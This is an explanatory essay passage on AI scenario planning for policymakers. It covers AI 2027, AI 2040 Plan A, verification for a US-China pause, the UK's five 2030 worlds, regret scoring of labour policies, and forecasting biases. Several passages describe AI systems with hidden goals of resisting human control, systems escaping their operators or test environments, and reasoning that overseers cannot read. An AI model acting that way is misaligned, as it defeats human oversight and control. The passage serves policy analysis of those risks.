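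In March 2027 OpenBrain's AI switches from reasoning in text to reasoning in strings of numbers that people cannot read. The team says in a note that if the first AI systems to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misbehaviour much more easily, and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". A briefer who cuts this note for length removes the best clue to what an official should watch.

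Sometimes a detail is unimportant but the broader claim behind it is essential. Lifland recalls giving a probability of only 10 or 20 per cent to the specific goals that the AI systems develop in the story. The race ending would work with many other goals, as long as they left out human welfare, so disputing the exact goals is not enough to dispute the ending.

### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo turned this way of writing into a test for policies in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The test is to write a plausible sequence of events in which the policy makes the world better. Being unable to write one is a serious warning, but writing one is only a minimum requirement. They compare the test to asking a building firm for blueprints and cost estimates, which help a client reject bad bids but don't oblige the client to accept a good-looking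 one.

They expect the test to expose six kinds of weakness. Some proposals turn out to have little content. A call for "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI sounds good but leaves the writer to work out who votes, on what, and who owns the computers. Others depend on a bad analogy. Governments have often responded to automation with retraining, but in a sequence where AI can do all knowledge work, the writer has to identify the jobs people retrain for and estimate how long it takes AI researchers to build robots that do those too.

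A proposal can also stop too early. Turner and Kokotajlo quote the essayist Gwern, who asks "Then what?" about the aim of beating China to human-level AI. People who want to win the race seldom say what the winner would do with its lead. If China will catch up within a year, the winner could spend that year sabotaging Chinese laboratories, selling China a licence or enjoying the growth.

Many plans also assume that rivals will behave helpfully. In the example of the hospital purchasing agents, suppose the health ministry subsidises a second supplier so that hospitals have a choice. The obvious response for the dominant company is to buy that supplier, whose owners have good reason to sell once the subsidy has raised the price. The ministry would then have paid for the merger it wanted to prevent. It could make the subsidy conditional on the supplier not being sold for ten years, and the writer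 would then have to ask what the company would try next.

The parts of a plan can contradict each other, or a policy can work but have no effect on the main danger. Turner and Kokotajlo's example of the second problem is a law making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. The law doesn't help the committee in *AI 2027* decide about Agent-4, because stopping means losing to a rival and continuing may mean losing control of the AI. Supporters of the law can answer that they are worried about criminals using AI while courts still work normally. Turner and Kokotajlo accept this answer, and agree that a modest measure need not change the ending. They suggest taking the sequence in which the measure does help and asking how likely it is, and how far the writer had to depart from the expected course of events to produce it.

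It is fair to ask how a policy would perform in the expected course of events, but the person who chose that course has an advantage in answering. A liability law fails in *AI 2027* because events move faster than the courts. In a slower sequence, it might be one of the better policies.

### The missing verification technology

Turner and Kokotajlo's best example comes from their work on what became *AI 2040: Plan A*. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could replace the best programmers. When they came to write the agreement, they saw that neither country could verify that the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist.

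Without a way to check, each government would fear that the other was secretly carrying on. A government that kept its word while the other cheated would fall behind, so both would have a reason to cheat and to expect cheating. The pause in the first draft therefore depended on both governments ignoring their incentives. With reliable inspection, a government that cheated would gain only the time until inspectors noticed.

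The team could repair the story in three ways. It could move the pause later, but the pause would then miss the milestone it was meant to precede. It could weaken the pause, limiting it to what inspectors can already see. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether one is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Or it could add an earlier programme to build verification technology, which is the option the team chose. They called the programme "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production.

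The change matters because of timing. Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten) that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. If the pause has to begin in January 2030, and installing the equipment and training inspectors takes six months, a two-year development programme must start by July 2027. In *Plan A*, AI does not dominate American politics until the 2028 presidential campaign. A government would therefore have to pay for the technology more than a year before the public debate that makes the agreement possible.

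Writing "the two countries should agree to a verified pause" as a sequence of events split it into two proposals, an urgent research programme and a later agreement to pause. Turner and Kokotajlo say that this changed their current policy priorities as well as the story. The research programme is also easier to propose, since one country can start it alone and keep the results if the talks fail.

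### A sequence that recommends

The team released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. Its announcement, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but governments delay it until 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is for development to take perhaps a decade, "as opposed to just a single year".

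The main branch point is the 2028 presidential campaign, in which candidates debate five plans. Plan D is to race at full speed. Plan C gives up a few months for safety while keeping ahead of China, and Plan B adds measures to slow China down, from export controls to sabotage or military strikes. Plan S shuts development down. The winner of the election chooses Plan A, a deal with China.

Under the deal, inspectors from both countries watch the few factories that make advanced chips and trace the chips already sold. The chips go to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Companies publish what they do in their training centres, while customers' use of AI stays as private as it is today. The two governments raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step. They stop for some years at roughly the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment.

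The team assumes that the United States makes only good decisions in this story. Alexander explains that other countries still follow their own interests and try to thwart the plan when that benefits them. China signs because it shares some of the fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie is an improvement. The team estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It then assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5 per cent and uses them to build a dangerous military AI, which would take more than ten years to set off a runaway improvement in AI. This is one reason the plan has a deadline of a decade or two instead of a fifty-year pause.

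The team also asked what would happen if the deal collapsed. In a Lawfare podcast interview in August 2026, Kokotajlo said that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much about ten times faster. If the last step to superintelligence would have taken a year when the countries signed, it would take about five weeks if they had built a hundred times as many chips by the time the deal broke down. A failed deal could therefore leave the world in more danger than no deal. The team proposes giving both governments switches that can destroy the data centres built since the signing, or putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each side could easily seize the other's.

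Whether these devices would work is open to doubt, but an essay recommending "international cooperation on AI" would probably never have reached the problem.

The team also noticed a mistake in the sequence only after publication. Almost nothing important happens in *Plan A* before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it is easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. On 5 August, less than a month after the release, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic rules. Kokotajlo also thinks Richard Ngo, a critic of the plan, may be right that the team reinforces the idea that there is a race to win by writing so much about a race with China.

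Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a sequence meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. He reports that the plan's authors individually gave it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that their analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the plan's chances from 15 to 18 per cent after an OpenAI system escaped from its test environment in July 2026.

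Friedman is right that *Plan A* does not test whether an American government would adopt it. A reader of the announcement pointed out that if voters disliked AI companies as much as the story suggests, a president might take the companies over, which none of the five plans includes. But the team did test what happens after adoption, including the possibilities that China cheats and that the deal fails, and it published a discouraging figure. A minister could reasonably use *Plan A* to learn what a slowdown would require, but would need a different sequence to learn how a slowdown could win a vote.

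### How a sequence misleads, and the team's replies

Turner and Kokotajlo acknowledge several drawbacks to writing sequences, and think the biggest is probably becoming too attached to one, since even a best guess about the future can be unlikely. They suggest writing many, with different starting conditions and branch points, and preferring policies that would also work in other plausible worlds. For this reason, the team gave *Plan A* a later default date than *AI 2027* and offered prizes for alternatives to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo has also welcomed *Europe 2031*, a sequence by other writers. But *Plan A* took most of the team's time for a year, and few ministries could pay for five sequences that detailed. Turner and Kokotajlo say that even a one-page sequence is better than none, and several conflicting one-page sequences are probably more useful to a minister than a single long one.

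In a story, well-founded steps look the same as guesses. As Turner and Kokotajlo put it, it would be awkward to write that "with 38% probability" the United States nationalises AI. *AI 2027* makes this worse by covering 2025 and 2026 in periods of several months and 2027 month by month. More happens in 2027, so it needs more space, but the dates become most precise where the team says its forecast is least certain. The team put warnings in boxes and footnotes, which help people who read the whole website but not an official who gets a two-page extract. Whoever writes the extract has to put the doubts into the main text.

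Readers also argue about the wrong details. The year in the title of AI 2027 drew so much attention that in November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been its single most likely date, and that its median dates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they began writing and 2028 when they published. The dates in a sequence can easily become outdated as its writers' views change, because changing one date means changing everything after it.

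Length is a related problem. Turner and Kokotajlo advise giving busy policymakers a list of the main ideas that they can scan. *Plan A* did not follow this advice. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 preferred *Plan A* to *AI 2027* but found it accessible only to the most committed readers, largely because it had no summary. The blogger therefore wrote one.

Finally, writers may become more confident because they have written something concrete, while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. Turner and Kokotajlo reply that sequences still leave less confusion than abstract arguments do, and that outside reviewers can find what remains. They give no evidence for the first claim, but the mistake about domestic regulation makes the second easier to believe. More than a hundred people commented on *AI 2027* before it came out, and afterwards the AI Futures Project invited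 sceptics to bet against it. One of them, Diego Basch, bet $100 that no AI would match the team's definition of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. To make a bet like this, both sides have to say which step they disagree about.

Kokotajlo would like governments to go further and have someone try to break their AI plans, as armed forces do with theirs. His example is a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans had their fleet waiting to the north, and it badly damaged the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed this result because they wrongly believed the Americans did not know the Japanese were coming.

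### AI as normal technology

Some critics reject the sequence from its first steps. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and people and organisations adopting those products. Adoption is usually slow, because firms have to change how they work and mistakes in places like hospitals can do serious harm. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they first had to reorganise their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking it.

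If they are right, almost every step in the sequence would go differently. A company that automates its programming would run into the next bottleneck, such as slow experiments, cautious customers or regulators, and there would be no sudden climb to superintelligence.

The two views also lead to conflicting policies. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, argue that a compromise between the two is unlikely to work. Restricting access to powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market and so worsen the dangers they care about more, such as companies exploiting people. Spreading open AI models widely would make society more resilient to ordinary misuse, but might release a superintelligence that nobody could control. They make an exception for measures such as transparency, which help in either case.

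In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI", roughly the ability to do nearly everything people can do, and that strong AGI arriving in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that it might not arrive this decade, that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that nobody has solved alignment. On policy, they all wanted AI kept away from important decisions and critical systems, more transparency and auditing, and governments better able to follow what the industry is doing. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, but that secret, runaway improvement in AI inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for it.

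For a briefer, the agreement means a minister can require reporting and audits, and hire people who understand AI, without first deciding who is right. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether and when strong AGI will come, and one response is to wait for evidence. A sceptical reader on Astral Codex Ten said he would support some international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10 per cent, put more than 20 per cent of workers out of a job, or created security threats far worse than those seen so far. He thought people who expect rapid change should be happy with these triggers, because they expect at least one to occur.

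The offer does badly against *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the committee votes on Agent-4 in October 2027 and superintelligence exists by December. Most of the change has taken place inside one company. The US government publishes its first estimate of economic growth about a month after each quarter ends, so the committee would receive the July to September figure around the time of its vote or later. The trigger would have to measure something inside the company, such as how much AI is speeding up its research.

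*Plan A* has the opposite problem if AI progress is slow. Another sceptic was content with a limit on AI capability because he did not expect progress to reach it. But the chip controls and inspections would still be in place, and a third reader worried about who would run them and what would stop those people from abusing their power. The team has not yet written a sequence of events for that case.

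## Building a set of end states and testing a policy against it

Writers of event sequences work out what happens next, while writers of end-state scenarios work out how one possible 2030 could differ from another. The UK Government Office for Science has produced two sets of end-state scenarios for AI. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains five worlds that a team wrote quickly in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June 2026, replaced them and explains the method behind both sets.

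### From uncertainties to worlds

The 2023 team first chose its critical uncertainties with the help of more than 70 experts: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. An important factor that looks settled, such as population ageing, would have been a poor choice because it would be the same in every world.

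The team then described two extremes for each uncertainty, limited to what could plausibly happen by 2030. In the 2026 version, AI is much better than today's even at the lowest level of capability, and some criminals still use AI even at the highest level of security.

Five uncertainties with two extremes each give 32 combinations. Some contradict themselves, and the team looked for these by comparing every outcome with every other. In the 2026 version, which has six uncertainties, one extreme is that firms use AI for a few tasks and allow it little freedom. An extreme of another uncertainty is that AI replaces large numbers of workers. Both can hardly be true in the same country, because firms cannot replace their staff with software they barely trust. Ruling out this pair removes 16 of the 64 combinations.

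In 2023 the comparison left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. They did not vote on likelihood, so slow progress occurring in two of the five worlds does not mean it has a two-in-five chance.

Comparing pairs of values becomes essential as the number of factors grows. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, describes a study with 14 factors and 47 possible values, which combine into more than 15 million worlds but only about a thousand pairs. The researchers in that study surveyed experts about each factor and used a computer to find four clusters in the experts' forecasts. This method is efficient, but the worlds can be no better than the forecasts, and they are unlikely to include an outcome that no expert expects.

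Another study, on European competition law, had five factors and 486 combinations, and assessed the law against each factor separately. This saves work but misses how factors change each other's effects. For example, someone who prefers human-level AI to arrive in twenty years rather than five might want it sooner if it turns out to be easy to control.

The last step is to write the narratives, which helps the writers find out whether their facts can all be true together. In two of the 2026 worlds, AI puts a great many people out of work. In one, the layoffs cut consumer spending so much that they cancel almost all the growth AI would have brought. In the other, the economy booms because company owners buy more luxuries and invest heavily. A reader who doubts that rich people's spending could make up for millions of lost wages can dispute that specific claim.

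### The five worlds of 2026

The team scored each world from 1 to 5 on the six uncertainties. A high score can be bad, since a 5 for displacement means AI has replaced large numbers of workers. A high score for distribution means many companies and countries have AI nearly as good as the best.

| World | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
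| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code but still needs people for open-ended work. Legal risk, unreliable systems and public opposition keep firms cautious, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable, but anyone can download a system almost as good as the best. Businesses and criminals both benefit, and some AI systems escape their operators' control and cause service outages.

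In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a person working remotely can do, but people still supervise most tasks. Unemployment is stable and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI is equally capable, and two American companies supply most of it. From 2029, firms automate whole jobs, only half of the people they replace find new ones, and most of the profits leave the country.

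In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly every kind of mental work. The leading system has developed a hidden goal of resisting human control and already runs critical systems.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. If a policy works in Augmented Growth but fails in Transformation Economy, more capable AI cannot be the reason, so officials can look at adoption or at who owns the companies.

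Take-Off has no such counterpart. In the 2023 set, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" combined the highest capability with a safety score of 4. The 2026 team merged it with a more dangerous world, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", and lowered the safety score to 1. No world now combines very fast progress with AI that people can control, so if a policy fails in Take-Off, the cause could be the speed, the loss of control or both.

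The team also separated job losses from adoption, because a country can use AI widely without losing many jobs. It added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture, since the first team had deliberately left out any largely favourable world. The old "Wild West" world became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1.

Scores from the two sets are not comparable, because each set describes the range that looked plausible when the team wrote it. The scores are also rough. For example, the 2026 report gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution in the narrative but a 2 in an annex.

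### Two other sets

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four trajectories that differ mainly in how fast AI progresses. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025. In Progress Slows, it is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. In Progress Continues, it can do many professional tasks that take a person a month and need only a computer. In Progress Accelerates, it matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities.

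Hobbs and colleagues explain how the world reached each trajectory and give reasons for and against believing it. The UK team did not give such reasons for each of its worlds. For Progress Stalls, Hobbs and colleagues cite airliners, whose speed rose greatly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. They conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four trajectories.

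A labour ministry could not test its policies on these trajectories alone, because they do not cover how many firms use AI or who loses work. It could use them, especially the variants, for the capability part of its own set. In the variant called "Forgetful AI", systems manage complicated tasks but cannot retain anything new after training. Such a system might handle an ordinary benefits claim well but never learn how the local office treats unusual ones. The UK team's single capability score cannot show that difference.

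The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, combined uncertainties much as the UK team did but then wrote event sequences. CFG's *The future of AI* has five stories, each with two endings. The stories differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control the best systems. In the story Plateau, progress slows until a leading company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending the run disappoints, investors leave, and people gradually find good uses for the AI they have. In the other the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and in December 2027 a group of researchers removes its safeguards. Governments ban such releases in 2028, but by then the model is on computers all over the world. A description of 2029 alone could mention both the ban and cybercrime without showing that the ban came too late.

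According to CFG's account of its method, the team listed 25 factors, kept nine, and turned them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. These questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. After expert review, these became the five stories, named Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

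Discarding a combination as irrelevant is riskier than discarding it as impossible. The CFG team left out worlds in which people can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because it thought worlds with misuse mattered more for policy, not because it considered the others unlikely. A ministry that uses this set to test a ban on releasing such models may therefore overrate the ban.

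The three sets have much in common, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the same people contributed to more than one of them. Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, advised the UK team on its 2026 report and gave CFG feedback. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, advised both the UK team and CFG. CFG's reviewers also included Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*. A briefer who wants a more independent view would have to look beyond this group.

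### Three policies in five worlds

Suppose a labour ministry has a fixed sum to spend before 2030. Policy A would pay small firms to adopt AI. Policy B would run an adult training service that changes its courses every year. Policy C would set up payments for people who lose their jobs to AI. Officials imagine each policy in each of the UK worlds and score it out of ten for how much good it does. The scores and weights here are fictional. The weights represent the ministry's view of how likely each world is, as the Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods.

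| World | Weight | A: adoption grants | B: training | C: payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 30% | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 25% | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 25% | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Transformation Economy | 10% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Take-Off | 10% | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| **Worst-case regret** | | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| **Weighted average** | | 6.5 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

Policy A does best in Slow Burn, where firms hesitate to use AI. It does badly in Take-Off, where firms need no encouragement and the grants would help spread systems that nobody controls. Policy C is almost useless in Slow Burn, because few people lose their jobs, but it is the best choice in Take-Off.

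A policy's regret in a world is the difference between its score and the best score that any policy on the list achieves there. The best score in Take-Off is C's 9, so A's regret is 7 and B's is 3. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any of the worlds. B has the lowest worst-case regret, at 3, compared with 7 for both A and C. But A has the highest weighted average, so a minister who trusts the weights would choose A, while one who could not survive a serious failure would choose B.

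Their disagreement depends on the combined probability of Transformation Economy and Take-Off. If the ministry keeps the relative weights of the first three worlds the same and divides the remaining weight equally between these two, Policy A has the higher average as long as their combined probability is below one third. Officials will probably find it easier to say whether that probability is above or below a third than to defend five separate weights.

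Averaging the scores without weights does not avoid the problem. The plain averages are 5.6 for A and 6.0 for B. If the set had included two versions of Slow Burn, A would average 6.0 and B 5.8, though nothing about the future or the policies would have changed. Regret has a similar weakness because it depends on which policies are on the list. Without C, A's worst-case regret falls from 7 to 4.

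The choice of worlds can matter just as much. The health department in England tested its plans on only three of the UK worlds, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that advanced AI will exist, and that what matters is how the health system uses it. If the labour ministry used only those three worlds, the worst-case regret of C would fall from 7 to 4, while A's would stay at 7. The health department's assumption is reasonable given recent progress in AI. But its selection leaves out Slow Burn, in which public opposition also keeps AI out of some parts of healthcare, and that could happen however capable AI became.

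Knowing why a policy scores low is often more useful than the score itself, because the reason may suggest a repair. Policy A does badly in Transformation Economy because the grants speed up layoffs. The ministry could add a trigger that stops the grants when unemployment passes 7 per cent and moves the remaining money into payments. If this raised A's scores to 6 in Transformation Economy and 5 in Take-Off, its worst-case regret would fall to 4 and its weighted average would rise to 7.0.

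### How a set of end states misleads

The repaired policy works only if the trigger comes in time, which the scores don't measure. In Transformation Economy, large and sudden layoffs begin in 2029, and the ministry may have spent most of the grants by the time unemployment passes 7 per cent. Policy C also depends on timing, because its score of 6 assumes that the payment system is ready when people need it. If the system takes two years to build, the ministry must start in 2027, when unemployment may still look normal. The UK narratives contain far too few dates to work out a timetable.

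The Government Office for Science also warns that the real future may move from one of its worlds into another. According to its notes on the years to 2040, for example, the customs and laws that keep people in charge of AI may weaken in Augmented Growth, making the country more like Transformation Economy. The complete automation of AI research there could then bring on something like Take-Off. If a country passed through all three, policy A's score would drop from 7 to 4 to 2, and firms that had rebuilt themselves around the grants could not easily go back.

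Five worlds allow 20 moves from one to another, but a ministry can learn a lot from testing three or four of them. The office suggests a similar exercise with shocks. Officials take something they expect to continue, such as the big technology companies staying close to the best AI, ask what would happen if it stopped, and see which world that would make more likely.

The UK teams left out anything their own government might do, so that officials can add one policy to a world and see what difference it makes. This also makes every world bleaker than it would probably be, and the report on the first set calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The rule is also hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes countries have agreed on safety standards for AI, and the UK is one of the five, so that world already includes action by the UK government.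 A policy can also change how likely each world is. Grants for adopting AI make Slow Burn less likely, for example, but the ministry's table uses the same weights for every policy.

End states go out of date quickly. The UK team wrote its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it less than fourteen months later. The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario was out of date almost from the start. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and assumed that AI in 2030 would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person four hours. The UK report puts the same measure at 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. Progress could still stall, but a briefer would have to describe a stall that starts from today's level.

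Readers may not notice when an end state has become outdated, because it contains little that they can check before its target year. CFG's Plateau had progress levelling off during 2026, and by the end of that year readers could see that it had not. To keep its end states from becoming outdated as quickly, the 2026 UK team focused on what people will still do better than AI and avoided describing particular models.

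### An extreme case taken for the baseline

Climate research shows what can go wrong with a set of scenarios after publication. Around 2010, researchers chose four pathways for greenhouse gases so that climate modellers could all use the same ones. The highest, RCP8.5, was named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by 2100. It assumed fast population growth, slow improvements in technology, no climate policy and several times as much coal burning by the end of the century. It was near the top of the range of published no-policy scenarios.

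Many later studies and news reports called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Some of its defenders pointed out that total emissions up to about 2020 had followed it closely, but the four pathways hardly differ in those early years, so the match is weak evidence about 2100. Scientists had a good reason to model an extreme pathway, since the effects of warming are easier to see when the warming is strong, but people misread the results as a forecast.

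Readers easily mistook RCP8.5, a world without climate policy, for the world that would follow if governments did nothing new, although other no-policy scenarios had much lower emissions. Since all five UK worlds leave out UK policy, a newspaper could likewise describe Take-Off as what will happen if the government does nothing new. The name of the OECD's Progress Continues may also lead readers to take rapid progress as the default.

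Several documents can repeat a label such as "the AI take-off scenario" without its original explanation. A briefer can prevent some of the resulting misunderstanding by putting the explanation in the same sentence as the name, for example "Take-Off, one of five worlds that experts chose for their variety", and by always showing an extreme world alongside others.

### Working backwards from a wanted world

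Backcasting restores some of the sequence of events that a set of end states leaves out. When officials use it, the Government Office for Science advises them to separate the steps the UK controls from those it can only influence.

If the labour ministry wants something like Augmented Growth, in which about half of businesses use AI and unemployment is stable, people who direct teams of AI agents in 2030 will need training in 2028 and 2029. Colleges therefore need teachers and courses by early 2028, and the ministry has to commission them in 2027. The grants for small firms should come later, because a firm that adopts AI before its staff can supervise it will find it easier to replace those staff. The backcast therefore combines policies A and B, which the stress test compared as alternatives, into one plan with training first.

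Other steps are outside the ministry's control. In Augmented Growth, people keep their jobs partly because computing power is scarce, which gives the labour market time to adapt. Another department may be trying to end that shortage by building data centres. The scenario also has strong safety standards because dangerous accidents, which no government can plan, pushed governments to agree on them. The ministry would need a substitute for both the shortage and the accidents, perhaps a legal requirement for human approval of certain decisions, or it would have to admit that its preferred future depends on luck.

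Backcasting does not solve the problem of ageing, because a plan that works back from an outdated picture of 2030 is outdated too. It also produces a single route to a single world, which is the main weakness of an event sequence. The ministry can reduce that weakness by working back from a second world that it does not want but could accept, such as Transformation Economy with a working payment system. The two routes share an early step, because both the training service and the payments need a way to identify people who have lost their jobs to AI. The ministry can start building one in 2027 without deciding which world it expects.

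## Saying how likely a sequence or an end state is

Most of what the labour ministry could do, apart from the early step that its two backcasts share, would waste money in some of the worlds, so somebody has to estimate how likely each world is. People tend to err either by believing a detailed story too readily or, having heard about that mistake, by multiplying the probabilities of its steps and dismissing the ending along with the story.

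### Detail lowers the odds and raises belief

Each event a writer adds to a story is one more thing that has to happen. In the example of the hospital purchasing agents, "one company supplies almost every hospital in 2030" covers every way that could happen. "A faulty update kills two patients, the minister keeps the agents, the company buys its rival, and in 2030 it supplies almost every hospital" covers only one of those ways, so it cannot be more likely. Many people still find the longer version easier to believe because it explains where the monopoly came from, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

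In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul to estimate probabilities. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. Poland was under martial law at the time, so an invasion did not seem far-fetched.

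The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the break in relations alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break together. These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers. The forecasters gave the combination more than three times the probability of one of its parts. They made a similar but smaller mistake about oil, giving a probability of 0.22 per cent to a 30 per cent fall in American consumption and 0.36 per cent to the same fall accompanied by a dramatic rise in prices.

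The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have misread "a break in relations" as a break without an invasion.

The two averages contradict each other, but the experiment cannot show which was wrong. The analysts who read about Poland may have given a good story too much credit. Or the others may have set their estimate too low because they forgot about Poland, perhaps the most likely route to a break, in which case the story helped its readers. A briefer can look for the difference by asking officials for the probability of an outcome before and after they read the sequence. If their estimate rises, they should be able to name something they learned, such as a takeover they hadn't considered, rather than say that the story hangs together.

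Rewording the question also helps. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies, as Collins reports in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second, narrower group. When they instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent made this mistake, and when students first had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55, only 11 per cent did.

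An official could likewise imagine 100 countries like her own and estimate in how many one company supplies nearly every hospital by 2030, and in how many of those the company got there by buying its rival. The gain may be smaller, because nobody can survey imagined countries as a doctor can survey men.

### Judging a future by how easily it comes to mind

Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed in *The Simulation Heuristic* that people often judge how likely an outcome is by imagining events running forward and noticing how easily they lead there. In a convincing story, each step is "downhill", meaning that it looks normal given the one before, and none is "uphill", such as a rare accident or a strange coincidence.

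Kahneman and Tversky suspected, from informal observation, that a story's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. That would lead readers to badly overestimate the likelihood of long sequences. If a story has seven steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a 48 per cent chance. A story with two steps, at 90 and 60 per cent, has a 54 per cent chance. The seven-step story will probably seem more likely because none of its steps looks doubtful. A briefer can correct for this by printing the cumulative probability beside each step, which for the seven-step story falls from 90 to 81 to 73 per cent and so on down to 48.

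Kahneman and Tversky also expected people to overrate the likelihood of outcomes that come about through dramatic events and underrate those that come about slowly. In AI briefings, this would make an escaped system seem too likely compared with a gradual change in which officials approve a little more of what the software suggests each year until nobody checks it. They offered this as a hypothesis and said that research was lacking, but an author can easily check whether every turning point in a sequence is a dramatic event.

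They worried most about plans, which are chains of intended steps. Each step will probably go well, so the planner imagines the whole plan going well. If a treaty timetable has ten steps and each is 95 per cent likely to finish on time, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will be late.

### Experts whose futures added up to 158 per cent

End states have a related problem. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Someone might give 20 per cent to "AI causes mass unemployment by 2030" and 30 per cent to "AI causes mass unemployment by 2030, whether in offices, call centres, software firms or anywhere else". Both wordings cover the same outcomes, but the longer one names some of the ways it could happen, which Brenner and Koehler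 call "unpacking".

When people judge a statement and its opposite, the two probabilities usually add up to 100 per cent. When they judge three or more possibilities separately, the total tends to exceed 100. Unpacking the alternatives to an outcome, by listing specific possibilities, makes the outcome seem less likely. So if a briefer writes two pages on each of four scenarios and one line on "something else", decision-makers will probably give "something else" too little probability. Unpacking a possibility does not always make it seem more likely, though. Psychologists later found that naming untypical examples can make it seem less likely, so a list of obscure occupations might lower people's estimates of the chance of mass unemployment.

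The psychologist Philip Tetlock observed the effect of unpacking on experts. During nearly twenty years of collecting predictions from political specialists, he put some of them through scenario exercises about the Japanese economy and the possible break-up of Canada. As Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the Canadian exercise took the question of whether the country would break up and split it into many branches, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of bitterness. The experts' probabilities added up to 100 per cent before the exercise and to 158 per cent across the branches.

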